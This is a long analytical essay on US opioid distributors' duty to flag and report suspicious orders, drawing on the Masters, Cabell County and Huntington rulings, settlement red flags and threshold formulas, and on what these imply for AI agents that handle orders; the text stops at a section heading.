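# What opioid distributors' failures teach about AI agents that must flag suspicious orders

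## Drug distributors, the duty to flag orders, and AI agents that handle orders

Drug distributors are wholesalers that buy medicines from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies and hospitals. US federal law restricts the sale of controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, because of the risk of abuse. Distributors of these drugs must look for orders that may supply the illegal market and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The distributors had software to flag such orders and staff to review them, but during the opioid epidemic they shipped many flagged orders without telling the DEA. Lawsuits and DEA proceedings have since documented in detail how this happened.

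Companies in other trades now give part of the same work to AI. An order-handling agent is an AI system that receives, checks, places or releases orders with some freedom to act, and its operator is the company that deploys it. Such an agent will eventually handle an order that should not go through. The distributors' conduct is a long, well-documented example of what can happen next, but it involved people and simple rules, and deciding how far it applies to AI requires argument and evidence.

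### The closed chain

The Controlled Substances Act, the federal law on these drugs, sets up what courts call a closed system. Judge Barbara Keenan (2025), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, explains that manufacturers sell to distributors, distributors ship to pharmacies, and pharmacies dispense to patients with a valid prescription from a doctor. Each of these businesses and doctors must register with the DEA, and manufacturers and distributors may sell only to other registrants. The purpose is to prevent diversion, the movement of legally made drugs into illegal channels.

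A registered pharmacy can still fill prescriptions that a corrupt doctor sells for cash, and every sale of the drugs before the prescription is filled will look lawful. In a September 2006 letter, the DEA official Joseph Rannazzisi warned distributors that they could not rely on a customer's registration and "turn a blind eye to the suspicious circumstances". The letter appears in Judge David Faber's 2022 findings in *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al*. Faber ruled for the distributors after a trial, and the Fourth Circuit vacated that judgment in 2025, but much of the factual background is undisputed.

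Faber also records how Chris Zimmerman, an executive at the distributor AmerisourceBergen, explained the trade at trial. The company bought from 2,000 manufacturers, stocked about 60,000 items and served more than 16,000 pharmacies. Manufacturers shipped about once a week, but the distributor shipped every day because pharmacies needed the goods the next day. Anything that pauses an order therefore disrupts the pharmacy and possibly harms a patient.

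The DEA leaves much of the work to the companies because, according to Keenan, it has limited resources and cannot effectively scrutinise every registrant, so registrants must police themselves. The agency does inspect distributors, and it requires them to report every shipment of prescription opioids to a database called ARCOS. But ARCOS only shows what has already left the warehouse. The distributor sees the order before it ships, and has the customer's history and a telephone number to call. The distributor must also judge the order itself, since Faber found that the DEA does not tell a company whether a given order is suspicious. In December 2007 Rannazzisi added that the agency did not endorse any particular system for finding such orders, and that companies should no longer read earlier communications as approval.

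### The text of the duty

The regulation at the centre of the record, 21 C.F.R. 1301.74(b), is three sentences long. As FindLaw reproduces it, a registrant must "design and operate a system to disclose to the registrant suspicious orders" and must inform the DEA's local field office when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or small, those that depart substantially from a normal pattern, and those that come unusually often or seldom. The text contains no quantity, percentage or deadline in hours or days, and companies and the DEA later fought over what "suspicious" means.

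Congress put the duty into statute in October 2018 through the SUPPORT Act, a package of laws on the opioid epidemic. The U.S. Code's *Suspicious orders* section, 21 U.S.C. 832, requires each registrant to design and operate a system that identifies suspicious orders and complies with privacy law. A registrant that discovers "a suspicious order or series of orders" must notify both the head of the DEA and the agent in charge of the local division. The section also gave the Attorney General a year to set up a central database. A report to the database counts as notice to the DEA, and the Attorney General must share information on suspicious orders with the states. The statute defines the term elsewhere. DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* gives the wording, under which suspicious orders "may include, but are not limited to" the same kinds that the regulation lists. Unusual size, pattern and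 frequency are therefore examples, and an order of ordinary size can be suspicious for another reason.

Judge Pillard's 2017 opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* uses short names for two of a distributor's duties. Under the Reporting Requirement, a distributor must run a system that identifies suspicious orders and must report those orders to the DEA. Under the Shipping Requirement, it must not ship a suspicious order unless due diligence, meaning investigation that could confirm or dispel the suspicion, shows that diversion is unlikely.

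Pillard calls the Reporting Requirement "relatively modest". The distributor hands over basic information, and DEA investigators combine it with reports from other points in the supply chain. A report is therefore useful even when the company that files it cannot tell what is going on. The Shipping Requirement is more demanding, since the distributor must either give up the sale or investigate the order. It appears in neither the regulation's three sentences nor section 832. The DEA set it out in a 2007 decision about the distributor Southwood Pharmaceuticals, and Rannazzisi's letters linked it to distributors' general duty to maintain effective controls against diversion.

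### The companies

McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) together handle 90% of US opioid distribution, according to Keenan. Opioids are only part of their business. McKesson alone distributed about a third of all medicines used in the United States in the year to March 2026, according to company figures in Distribution Strategy Group's *McKesson Bets on AI to Strengthen Healthcare Distribution* (2026).

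Masters Pharmaceutical was a smaller supplier that sold to pharmacies across the country. It is prominent in the record because the DEA revoked its registration, which ended its trade in controlled drugs, and the D.C. Circuit let the revocation stand. Judge Pillard's opinion also clearly describes a monitoring system, the software and staff procedures that a distributor uses to detect suspicious orders. Masters' software compared each order with the same pharmacy's orders over the previous six months. It flagged orders that exceeded a threshold quantity of a drug, came unusually often, or came at odd times. Flagged orders were put on hold until someone decided what to do with them.

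Masters' written procedure left the remaining steps to employees. An employee had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. The employee also had to obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and review the customer's whole file, including notes of any visits to the premises. Masters could ship the order if everything was consistent; otherwise, it had to report the order and refuse it. The DEA's complaint was about what employees did in practice, which often differed greatly from the written procedure.

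### Cabell County

Cabell County, West Virginia, and its main city, Huntington, sued the three large distributors in 2017, and the trial produced an unusually detailed record of the opioid epidemic in one place. Between 2001 and 2018, 1,151 people in the county died of drug overdoses, and 1,002 of those deaths involved opioids. The yearly rate of fatal overdoses rose from 16.6 per 100,000 people in 2001 to 213.9 in 2017. Judge David Faber found that about 2,500 babies in the county had been born with symptoms of drug withdrawal since 2010.

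The county received about 122 pills per person per year between 2006 and 2014, or some 1,100 per person over the nine years. Keenan's opinion mistakenly gives "a total of 122.1 dosage units per person" for the whole period, a dosage unit being one pill of any strength. The number comes from Craig McCann, a data analyst who testified for the plaintiffs. Mountain State Spotlight (2021) reported his testimony as 122 doses per person each year, against about 40 nationally, and 109.8 million doses in all. If 122 were the nine-year total, the county would have needed about 900,000 residents. An annual rate of 122 implies about 100,000, which is close to the roughly 92,000 implied by Faber's findings, where 8.9% of the population is 8,200 people. West Virginia as a whole received 72 pills per person per year, according to iNFOnews.ca's report of the same testimony, so the county's rate was high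 even for a hard-hit state.

The three defendants supplied about 90% of the county's pills. According to McCann's analysis, AmerisourceBergen supplied about eight times as many doses per head there as it did nationally, and Cardinal about four times as many. Nearly all of each company's shipments came from a single distribution centre, so that centre's records contained the pattern.

None of this shows that the distributors caused the 1,002 deaths. The count covers all opioids, including heroin, and Keenan accepts that doctors who prescribed in good faith were a major factor in the rising supply. Large volumes can also have an innocent explanation. About 76% of what McKesson shipped into the county went to a Veterans Affairs clinic, a federal facility for military veterans.

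### Two ways to be wrong about one order

Suppose a pharmacy that normally buys 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month orders 15,000. If a hospice has opened nearby and all the tablets will go to its patients, the order is legitimate, and flagging, blocking or reporting it is a false positive. If a clinic that sells prescriptions has opened nearby and most of the tablets will soon be resold illegally, it is a false negative when the software lets the order pass, or when the software flags it and a reviewer then releases it.

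The hospice's order and the clinic's order may look identical to the distributor. Lowering the threshold stops more bad orders but also more good ones, and only more information can improve that tradeoff. A pharmacist whose legitimate order is stuck will call within the day, but the distributor may never learn that an order was diverted, because it looks like any other completed sale.

### What order-handling agents do at the end of 2026

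Much of the AI that now handles orders does clerical work that used to need a person because the paperwork was so messy. Conexiom, a company in Vancouver, sells software that turns emails, spreadsheets, handwritten notes, photographs and text messages into orders a distributor's computers can process. It also detects exceptions and turns staff corrections into routines it can repeat. According to the company, as reported in *AI工具深度整合批發分銷業訂單處理 挑戰傳統人力工作模式* (何, 2026), the platform handles more than 1.5 billion order lines a year with an accuracy above 95%. It is unclear whether that means accuracy per line, but if it does, errors could still affect tens of millions of lines a year.

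Some companies have gone further and let the software act. Lemvigh-Müller, Denmark's largest wholesaler of steel and technical equipment, receives thousands of supplier order confirmations as emails and PDFs. SAP's *Lemvigh-Müller* (2026) describes a group of agents that read the confirmations, compare them and act on them, with more than 90% of the work "touchless", meaning done without human involvement. Danfoss, a Danish engineering group, uses a system from Go Autonomous to process customer orders. Google Cloud, which hosts the system, says it could cut processing time from 42 hours to under a minute. Both accounts are vendors' customer stories and warrant caution, particularly the second, which says only that the time saving is "potentially" available.

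The published uses of AI in pharmacy supply are more cautious. Distribution Strategy Group's *McKesson Posts Record Revenues, Drives AI Deep into Distribution Operations* (2026) reports that McKesson uses AI to plan its supply chain and run robots in new warehouses. In April 2026, TraceLink, a supply-chain software company, launched agents that take part in transactions between trading partners. None of these systems is publicly known to decide whether an order of controlled drugs ships.

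Operators differ most in how much authority they give their agents. GrubMarket's new agent for food distributors only drafts purchase orders, and staff can review each draft before they create the order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate terms and close deals while companies are still working out how much authority software should have. A middle option is an agent that handles routine orders alone and escalates the rest to a person with the authority to decide.

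### How far the comparison holds

An AI agent that handles orders is in much the same position as a distributor's order desk. There are too many orders for a person to read them all, so a rule or model has to choose which ones a person sees. A distributor knows what it sold to a pharmacy, but it doesn't automatically know what the pharmacy bought elsewhere or who received the pills. Some of that ignorance was avoidable. Masters could ask its customers for dispensing records, and an expert at the Cabell County trial testified that the three large distributors had access to data that would have revealed the doctors with extreme prescribing habits. Similarly, an agent has only the records its operator connects to it.

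The customer, who is usually the first person asked to explain an order, wants the goods, and the seller wants the sale. The Australian wholesaler Metcash is exploring an agent that would automate its retailers' ordering, and iTnews' *Metcash exploring agentic AI to automate retail ordering* reports that the aim is to win loyalty and orders. That is a normal commercial aim, but drug distributors' staff worked in a similar setting when they had to decide whether to delay a good customer's order.

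The differences are at least as important. The distributors' software did arithmetic on past orders, and people made the decisions. A present-day agent can read a customer's letter, weigh it against the file and write up its reasons, so it may avoid some of the failures in the record and add others. It is also far faster. If it handles an order in under a minute, nobody will happen to notice something odd while the paperwork sits on a desk. But it could also read a pharmacy's entire file for every flagged order, which a busy employee will not do. Speed helps less with evidence that is not in any file. Masters' staff were supposed to look out for queues at strange hours and out-of-state number plates in the car park, and somebody has to go to the pharmacy to see those.

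Unlike human reviewers, AI agents can be copied. Two human reviewers will usually have somewhat different blind spots, so one may catch an order that the other misses. If an operator runs the same model at every warehouse, a kind of suspicious order that it misses once is likely to be missed everywhere, and competing distributors that buy the same product will share the weakness. That would hurt a reporting system whose value, on Pillard's account, comes from combining what different companies notice. Copying also makes repair easier, since one correction can reach every copy. How strongly the errors of real agents coincide needs to be measured, and will depend on the model and on the instructions each operator gives it.

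Finally, an agent is not a legal person. The regulation and the statute place their duties on registrants, which are companies or professionals that can lose a licence. Rannazzisi's 2006 letter called registration "the primary incentive for compliance" with the rules. An agent holds no registration, so that incentive can affect it only through how its operator instructs it and checks its work. Most goods carry no such reporting duty. The drug rules don't bind an agent that buys steel or groceries, or its operator, though the operator might choose to borrow from them.

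## What makes an order suspicious

An order is suspicious when something about it, or about the customer who placed it, gives reason to suspect diversion. The difficulty is deciding how strong that reason must be, and much of the Masters case depended on the answer. A distributor that requires too strong a reason will report almost nothing and still believe that it is complying.

### Suspicion and likelihood

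Gail Randall, the administrative law judge who first heard the DEA's case against Masters, held in June 2014 that a distributor had to report an order only if it believed diversion was likely. By that standard, she found only one suspicious order that Masters had failed to report, which Englewood Specialty Pharmacy in Florida had placed the day before Masters cut the pharmacy off. She recommended that Masters keep its registration.

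The DEA's Acting Administrator disagreed in *Masters Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Decision and Order* (2015), writing that Randall had confused the standard for reporting an order with the standard for shipping it. Whether a distributor may ship an order depends on the likelihood of diversion, but it must report any order that is suspicious, which takes "far lower" evidence. He cited Black's Law Dictionary, which defines suspicion as the apprehension or imagination of something wrong on "inconclusive or slight evidence, or possibly no evidence". He also compared the rule with reasonable suspicion, the standard for a brief police stop, which requires specific facts but no proof that a crime is likely. He concluded that the standard for reporting an order is lower than probable cause, which police need for an arrest.

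Suppose a distributor knows from experience that one in ten orders of a certain kind is diverted to illegal use. Each such order is probably legitimate, but a one-in-ten chance of diversion is clearly grounds for suspicion. Under Randall's test, the distributor would report none of these orders, and the DEA would never hear about the diverted ones. Under the Acting Administrator's test, it would report every order it could not clear by investigation, and most reports might concern honest customers. The law sets no numerical threshold for either test.

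The Acting Administrator set an upper limit on the evidence that suspicion needs, but his lower limit is vague. "Possibly no evidence" can't work as a standard because a reviewer could then suspect every order. Pillard left those words out when she quoted the definition in 2017. Reasonable suspicion would be a sensible minimum because it requires specific facts, but the Acting Administrator mentioned it only as a comparison.

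He and Randall also disagreed about when a distributor has discovered a suspicious order. The regulation requires a report "when discovered", and Randall took this to cover only orders that the company had recognised as suspicious. In March 2010, records from City View, another Florida pharmacy, showed that it was dispensing almost twice as much oxycodone as in the previous September. Masters did not review the account until December, so on Randall's view it discovered nothing before then. The DEA rejected this reading because it would encourage companies to ignore evidence. It held that a company has discovered a suspicious order once it has the relevant information, even if it ignores that information. But the Acting Administrator also refused to make companies search the old orders of customers they had dropped, because the agency had never given notice of such a duty.

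### Masters' innocent orders

Masters told the D.C. Circuit that its software held every suspicious order and many innocent ones. On this account, an order became suspicious only when an employee had investigated it and decided it was. The claim about innocent orders is plausible, because the software held any order that raised a pharmacy's purchases of a drug over 30 days above the highest monthly total of the previous six months. If a pharmacy's monthly purchases vary at random around a steady level, the latest month will be the highest of the seven about one time in seven.

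Pillard answered that the regulation defines a suspicious order, whatever a company's own policy says. She reasoned that an order that departs from a six-month trend is unusual in the ordinary sense of the word, so it was suspicious when the software held it and remained so until an employee dispelled the suspicion. She added that Masters, in its own manual, described the software as holding orders that "meet or exceed" the regulation's criteria. Masters' paperwork was not consistent on this point, since another passage, which the DEA quotes, refers to "potentially suspicious orders".

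Pillard's other answer accepted Masters' premise for the sake of argument. If a hold did not mean that an order was suspicious, only the employees' investigation could identify suspicious orders, and employees routinely failed to investigate. Masters would then have had no working system for identifying suspicious orders, although the regulation requires every registrant to operate one.

The second answer seems stronger because it doesn't depend on what a hold means. It lets a company use software that flags too many orders, as long as someone then sorts them properly. The first answer relies partly on the court's deference to the DEA's reading of its own regulation. It could also give companies a reason to make their software less sensitive, since each extra hold might create another order to report.

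A company that investigates an order hoping to ship it must dispel all the red flags, the signs that the customer may be diverting drugs. According to Pillard, employees must actually follow a written procedure like Masters', record the customer's explanation, and investigate further if it conflicts with other information. Englewood shows why a distributor can't rely on the customer's word alone. In September 2008 its staff told Masters that 30% of the prescriptions it filled were for controlled drugs, but its dispensing records showed nearly 70%.

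### Unusual compared with what?

Masters' software compared a pharmacy's orders only with its own past orders, so a pharmacy that had always placed enormous orders would look normal. In a December 2007 letter, which Faber quotes, Rannazzisi had already told distributors to also consider the ordering patterns of their other customers and of the relevant part of the industry.

At the DEA hearing, Masters offered such a comparison in its defence. Joanna Shepherd-Bailey, an expert in statistics, compared monthly oxycodone shipments to the seven Florida pharmacies at issue with shipments to all of Masters' Florida pharmacies between April 2009 and July 2011. She testified that fewer than half of the monthly shipments to the seven were statistically significant at the 0.05 level, and concluded that the shipments were not unusually large.

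The DEA found this unpersuasive, partly because Masters had never done such an analysis while it was supplying the pharmacies. The comparison also covered only Florida during an acknowledged oxycodone epidemic, so a corrupt pharmacy could look ordinary beside other corrupt pharmacies. It also left out everything else Masters had learned about the seven pharmacies. The statistic only weakly supports her conclusion, too. At the 0.05 level, an ordinary pharmacy should stand out in roughly one month in twenty, so standing out in "fewer than half" of months could still be many times the normal rate.

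### Signs beyond size, pattern and frequency

The regulation says that suspicious orders "include" those of unusual size, pattern or frequency, and Masters argued that this was a complete list. It pointed out that the 1971 draft had read "may include, but are not limited to", and that the final text dropped "but are not limited to" after companies objected to the proposed security rules. The DEA replied that those objections concerned many provisions, and that "include" normally introduces examples. The Acting Administrator's better argument was that, on Masters' reading, a distributor that knew a pharmacy was diverting drugs would have nothing to report as long as the pharmacy kept ordering its usual amount. Pillard agreed with him. The current statutory definition, as the DEA gives it in its guidance, uses the same words as the 1971 draft.

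Many of the other signs concern the pharmacy's business as a whole. In the earlier Southwood case, a DEA representative told the distributor that controlled drugs make up 5% to 20% of what a typical retail pharmacy dispenses. At City View the figure was 60%, and at Tru-Valu Drugs, also in Florida, it was 60% to 80%. Cash is another sign because it is harder to trace than a card payment or an insurance claim. Pillard notes that customers at The Drug Shoppe paid cash for 85% of controlled prescriptions. Sales at a loss are also suspicious, because a pharmacy cannot survive on them unless it makes the money back elsewhere, possibly by selling the same drug illegally at a higher price. Medical Plaza Pharmacy paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32.

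The most systematic list of red flags comes from the 2022 settlement between the three large distributors and US states. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), the exhibit that sets out how the companies must monitor orders for ten years, defines nine. Several refer to "highly diverted" drugs, a list of ten that includes oxycodone, fentanyl and the sedative alprazolam.

| Red flag | What the distributor looks for | Where the evidence is |
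|---|---|---|
| Overall ratio | Large orders of highly diverted drugs relative to non-controlled drugs | Distributor's sales records |
| Ratio for one drug | The same comparison for each highly diverted drug or drug family | Distributor's sales records |
| Growth | Orders of controlled drugs growing much faster than orders of other drugs | Distributor's sales records |
| Formulation | Heavy ordering of products that people often abuse, such as 2 mg alprazolam | Distributor's sales records |
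| Distant patients | Many patients from outside the area, allowing for how far patients travel for other drugs | Pharmacy's dispensing data |
| Cash | A high share of cash payments, allowing for the share on other drugs | Pharmacy's dispensing data |
| Prescribers | Leading prescribers more than 50 miles away; identical prescriptions for many patients; or five or fewer prescribers behind more than half of prescriptions for highly diverted drugs | Pharmacy's dispensing data |
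| Official action | Discipline or law enforcement action over controlled drugs in the past five years against the pharmacy, its pharmacists or its leading prescribers | Public records |
| Termination | Another distributor's decision to stop supplying the customer with controlled drugs | Due diligence files and a shared clearinghouse |

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A pharmacy beside a cancer clinic will dispense a lot of opioids, uninsured patients pay cash, and people in rural areas often travel a long way for goods and services. The settlement partly addresses this by using the pharmacy's other sales as a baseline. If 40% of customers pay cash for controlled drugs and for everything else, the cash payments are little reason for suspicion, but if 85% pay cash for controlled drugs and 10% for everything else, the difference needs an explanation.

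The settlement's prescriber flag gives figures for distance and concentration, but most of its other flags depend on imprecise words such as "significant". Each company chooses its own metrics, and an outside monitor reviews them and may suggest changes. The list of flags omits sales at a loss.

It would have missed some of the evidence against Tru-Valu too. Masters' inspector visited the pharmacy in August 2010 and found a long queue in mid-afternoon. Signs there limited customers to 180 tablets of 30 mg oxycodone and told them to bring a recent MRI report. On 1 and 8 November, Masters filled orders for 40,800 oxycodone tablets, which its software apparently did not hold. The DEA still found these orders suspicious because of what Masters already knew about the pharmacy. Masters stopped selling it controlled drugs only after Mallinckrodt, a drug manufacturer, wrote to raise concerns.

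### The order or the customer?

The courts in the Huntington case disagreed about whether a distributor is judging the order or the pharmacy when the pharmacy's whole business makes an ordinary-looking order suspicious.

The local governments counted any pills that fell into illicit hands as diverted, however they got there. The distributors argued that their duty ended when the pills reached a registered pharmacy. Faber thought the first view too broad and the second too narrow. In his view, distributors had to avoid supplying pharmacies that were "essentially acting as adjuncts of the illicit market", but they did not have to police the customers of legitimate pharmacies. He read the Masters and Southwood decisions as being about pharmacies that were themselves in the business of diversion. The wording gives some support to this reading, since the Acting Administrator had written about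 red flags indicating "that a customer is engaged in diversion".

Faber also had practical reasons. A distributor doesn't see patients, has no expertise in judging prescriptions and cannot compel anyone to answer questions. It can stop a pharmacy's order but can't pick out the part that will go to dishonest patients, so stopping the order would also hurt patients who need the drugs. He found no evidence that any pharmacy the defendants supplied in Cabell County was diverting drugs.

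The Fourth Circuit rejected his test in October 2025. Keenan pointed out that the test does not appear in the Controlled Substances Act or the regulations, which require companies to identify suspicious orders. She held that the duty is "ongoing and applies to each order" of controlled drugs from a pharmacy. Her main argument was that irregular orders can reveal a problem early, but by the time a pharmacy is plainly serving the illicit market, much of the damage has been done. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to assess the distributors' conduct under the correct standard.

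Suspicion depends on the test when a licensed pharmacy faithfully fills the prescriptions of one reckless doctor. Under Faber's test, the distributor would find nothing suspicious, because the pharmacy is not an adjunct of the illicit market, however many of the pills patients later resell. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, the distributor must examine each order. While the doctor's practice is growing, the orders will rise above the pharmacy's normal pattern, and the distributor will have to report them or find out why they rose. A competent investigation would soon identify the doctor.

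But examining each order can also fail. If the doctor has been prescribing at the same reckless rate for ten years, every order will resemble the one before, so comparing it with the pharmacy's history will reveal nothing unusual. The distributor will notice the problem only if it looks at who writes the prescriptions. The settlement's prescriber flag would catch this doctor if the distributor had the pharmacy's data. The most workable approach is therefore to judge each order, using what is known about the pharmacy, its patients and its prescribers as evidence. Keenan's definition of diversion is broad enough for this, since it covers any transfer of legally prescribed drugs for illicit purposes.

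The example is a little artificial, because pharmacists have their own duty to resolve red flags before they dispense. A pharmacist who fills hundreds of identical prescriptions from one doctor may soon stop counting as innocent. Still, something close to it happened in Cabell County. Deleno Webb prescribed over 14 million opioid doses between 1997 and 2017, and Philip Fisher prescribed more than 10 million between 1997 and 2012. Each averaged over 600,000 a year, and both eventually lost their medical licences. One pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of doctors who often prescribed "troublesome" drugs, and the list included both of them.

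These figures also weaken one of Faber's central findings, that 99% of doctors acted in good faith and that doctors determined the volume of opioids. Keenan cites trial evidence that the top 1% of prescribers in the county accounted for over 40% of opioid doses in a given year. The top prescribers may not be the doctors who acted in bad faith, but we can infer little about where the pills came from by counting honest doctors.

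Faber's practical objections apply mostly to cutting off supply and have much less force against reporting. A distributor that reports the reckless doctor's pharmacy does not have to judge any prescription, and the DEA has investigative powers the distributor lacks. It is harder to decide whether the distributor should also ship the order, because the pharmacy's other patients depend on the same delivery.

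### What an agent would need

To apply this standard, an order-handling agent needs more than the distributor's own sales records, which cover only four of the nine red flags. From those records alone, it could not detect distant patients, unusual cash payments or dominant prescribers, however well it reasoned. The settlement does not require distributors to obtain dispensing data from every pharmacy, so an operator would have to decide when the agent may ask for it. The operator should also make sure the agent reads the information it already has. If courts treated an agent's files as Masters' files were treated, an unread report in a connected database would count as information the company had obtained.

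Some evidence suggests that context matters for machine learning as well. *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (Hogue, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested a model designed to identify unusual medication orders and pharmacological profiles. Between April and August 2020, 25 clinical pharmacists rated 12,471 orders and 1,356 profiles as typical or atypical. The model matched their ratings poorly for orders but satisfactorily for profiles, on a score that rewards finding atypical cases without raising too many false alarms. The pharmacists considered the model a useful screening tool. This is only indirect evidence about diversion, because the model was looking for clinically unusual prescribing. It also predates present-day language models.

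The agent also needs a written standard of evidence. An operator that tells it to report orders that are "probably" fraudulent repeats Randall's mistake. The instructions should set separate standards for reporting an order and for shipping it, and specify which other customers to use for comparison.

They should also explain how to treat several red flags at once. Many fraud-detection systems combine the evidence into one risk score, which can conflict with the DEA's rule that an investigation must dispel every red flag. A pharmacy with local patients, steady growth and a clean disciplinary record might get a low score even if customers paid cash for 85% of its controlled prescriptions. Under the DEA's rule, the unexplained cash payments alone would keep the order suspicious. An agent could follow that rule by keeping a list of open red flags and closing each one only when there is a verified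 explanation for it.

An operator should expect this to require a lot of investigation. If each of nine independent checks wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate pharmacies, about 37% of those pharmacies would have at least one unresolved warning sign. The real checks overlap, so the figure would probably be lower.

Finally, the agent needs a rule for warning signs that nobody listed. *Injunctive Relief* requires distributors to investigate when they receive "other reliable information" that a customer may be involved in diversion, and to work with the states to find more red flags. A language model could help here because it can read an inspector's note about a sign demanding MRI reports and work out why that is odd. But the same inspector described Tru-Valu's customers as mostly young, thin, tattooed and casually dressed, and the DEA counted this among the indications of illegitimate activity.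 An agent that generalised from that description could end up suspecting pharmacies because of how their patients look. It would be safer to require the agent to state the new fact, explain how it bears on diversion, and escalate the order to a person who can decide whether it should count.

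## How order thresholds are set and how they fail

A distributor can't check every order against every red flag, so it needs a quick way to pick which orders people will examine. The distributors in the record relied mainly on thresholds, which were monthly limits on each drug for each customer. An order that stayed under the limit could ship without further scrutiny. If the limit is too high, carefully investigating the orders above it makes little difference.

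### Four formulas

Pillard describes the formula that Masters used, and Keenan describes those of the three large distributors.

| Distributor | Monthly limit on a drug | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | The customer's highest monthly total in the previous six months | The customer's own past |
| AmerisourceBergen | Three times the customer's average over the previous four months | The customer's own past |
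| Cardinal | Four times the average for pharmacies of similar size | Other pharmacies |
| McKesson | The customer's average past purchases times a multiplier | The customer's own past |

The table simplifies a longer history. Faber found that AmerisourceBergen's formula dates from 1998. Staff could change the multiplier for a family of drugs, and some DEA field offices asked them to raise it. In 2007 the company began grouping customers by type and size and gave each group its own thresholds, again with a multiplier of three. Keenan's description therefore seems to fit the older system better. McKesson used three times the monthly average before 2008. It then based limits on each pharmacy's past purchases, with a "buffer" for ordinary variation. In 2015 it adopted an outside firm's algorithm that also compares similar pharmacies in the same area.

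Cardinal's formula did not give a pharmacy a higher limit for having always bought too much, but it set loose limits for small customers. If pharmacies in the smallest group bought 5,000 tablets a month on average, each would have a limit of 20,000, and one that normally bought 2,000 could increase its orders tenfold without being flagged. In 2012 Cardinal switched to estimating how busy a pharmacy was from all the prescriptions it filled, then using national data to work out a normal mix of drugs for a pharmacy that busy.

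The DEA endorsed none of these formulas, according to Keenan, although the companies had some reason to think otherwise. Faber quotes a 1984 letter in which the agency said a three-times system appeared "appropriate for implementation", and McKesson copied that letter into its manual. In 1998 a DEA official wrote to AmerisourceBergen's predecessor "to grant approval" of its new system. In a December 2007 letter, which the DEA quotes in its Masters decision, Rannazzisi disowned any such approvals. He also told companies that they need not wait for a "normal pattern" to develop, because an order's size alone can make it suspicious. A formula that only multiplies a customer's past purchases can't be used to flag a new customer's first order, because that customer has no past purchases.

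### Six alternatives

At the Cabell County trial, the local governments tried to show what other formulas would have caught. James Rafalski, a former DEA investigator, proposed six, and McCann applied them to the distributors' shipments into Huntington and the county. Faber's findings give the results for oxycodone:

| Method | Rule | AmerisourceBergen | Cardinal | McKesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
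| A | Highest figure from the previous six months; after one flag, every later order counts as suspicious | 90.6% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| B | Highest month of the first six, with no later updates; only orders above it count | 29.4% | 65.9% | 20.2% |
| C | Twice the state or national average over twelve months | 81.8% | 81.5% | 60.4% |
| D | Three times that average | 65.3% | 55.7% | 25.2% |
| E | 8,000 pills per customer per month | 81.5% | 77.2% | 52.7% |
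| F | A maximum daily quantity, taken from one distributor's list | 97.3% | 96.2% | 93.2% |

The percentages are shares of the oxycodone pills each company shipped to the area. For McKesson, they range from 20% to 93%. Methods A and B both base their limit on the highest figure in six months of purchases, and they differ mainly in what happens after the first flag. Method A assumes that nobody ever clears the customer, and Faber found that 96% of the orders it flagged were flagged only because of this assumption.

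He found all six methods unpersuasive. Rafalski had assumed that the distributors never cleared a flagged order by investigating it, had written his report without looking at any of the orders his methods flagged, and said he would not use Methods C to F himself. He also had not estimated how many opioids patients in the area needed. Method B avoided some of these problems, but its limit stayed fixed even as doctors prescribed more, and the fixed limit alone accounted for 89% of its flags.

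Faber had admitted the methods as evidence a few days before he issued those findings. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia et al v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation*, Faber (2022) reasoned that there are "innumerable ways to set flagging criteria". The distributors complained that the results differed by 400%, which he blamed on the vague legal duty and the lack of guidance about how flagging systems should work.

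He was right that we can't tell from these percentages how many orders were suspicious. Even Method D's result for AmerisourceBergen, which seems to mean that most of its pills went to pharmacies buying over three times the average, is hard to interpret because the record does not make clear whether Method D also counted every order after the first flag. But the table does show that the results depend heavily on choices a company might treat as technical details, such as whether a limit moves and how a first flag affects later orders.

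### A limit that grows with the orders

AmerisourceBergen's older formula shows what can go wrong when a limit changes over time. Suppose a pharmacy has bought 1,000 pills of a drug every month and then increases its orders by 50% a month. Suppose also that the distributor recalculates the limit monthly, ships every order and includes it in the average, and makes no other checks.

| Month of growth | Order | Average of previous four months | Limit |
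|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 3,375 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 1,438 | 4,313 |
| 4 | 5,063 | 2,031 | 6,094 |
| 12 | 129,746 | 52,059 | 156,176 |

The pharmacy never exceeds the limit, although after a year it is buying about 130 times as much as before. From the fourth month on, the limit stays about 20% above the order.

To find the growth rate at which the limit does trip, let each month's order be *g* times the one before. The previous four orders are then the current order divided by *g*, *g*², *g*³ and *g*⁴. Three times their average is smaller than the current order only if

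1/*g* + 1/*g*² + 1/*g*³ + 1/*g*⁴ < 4/3.

At *g* = 1.5, the sum is about 1.60, so the order passes. The sum falls to 4/3 when *g* is just under 1.65, so orders must grow by about 65% a month to exceed the limit.

A real pharmacy is unlikely to grow so smoothly for a year, but slower growth is even easier to miss. At 10% a month, purchases triple in a year, and the limit stays about 2.4 times each order. The formula is much better at catching sudden jumps. In 2008 the DEA alleged that one of Masters' customers had increased its purchases of hydrocodone, another opioid, from 30,000 doses to over five times as many in one month. If that pharmacy had been buying 30,000 a month until then, a three-times limit would have stopped it at 90,000.

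A fixed limit would catch the steady increase. If the company had kept the first limit of 3,000, the third month's order of 3,375 would have exceeded it. Method B does roughly this, and Faber's objection applies here too, because honest pharmacies also grow and a fixed limit will eventually flag most of their orders.

### False alarms under a tighter limit

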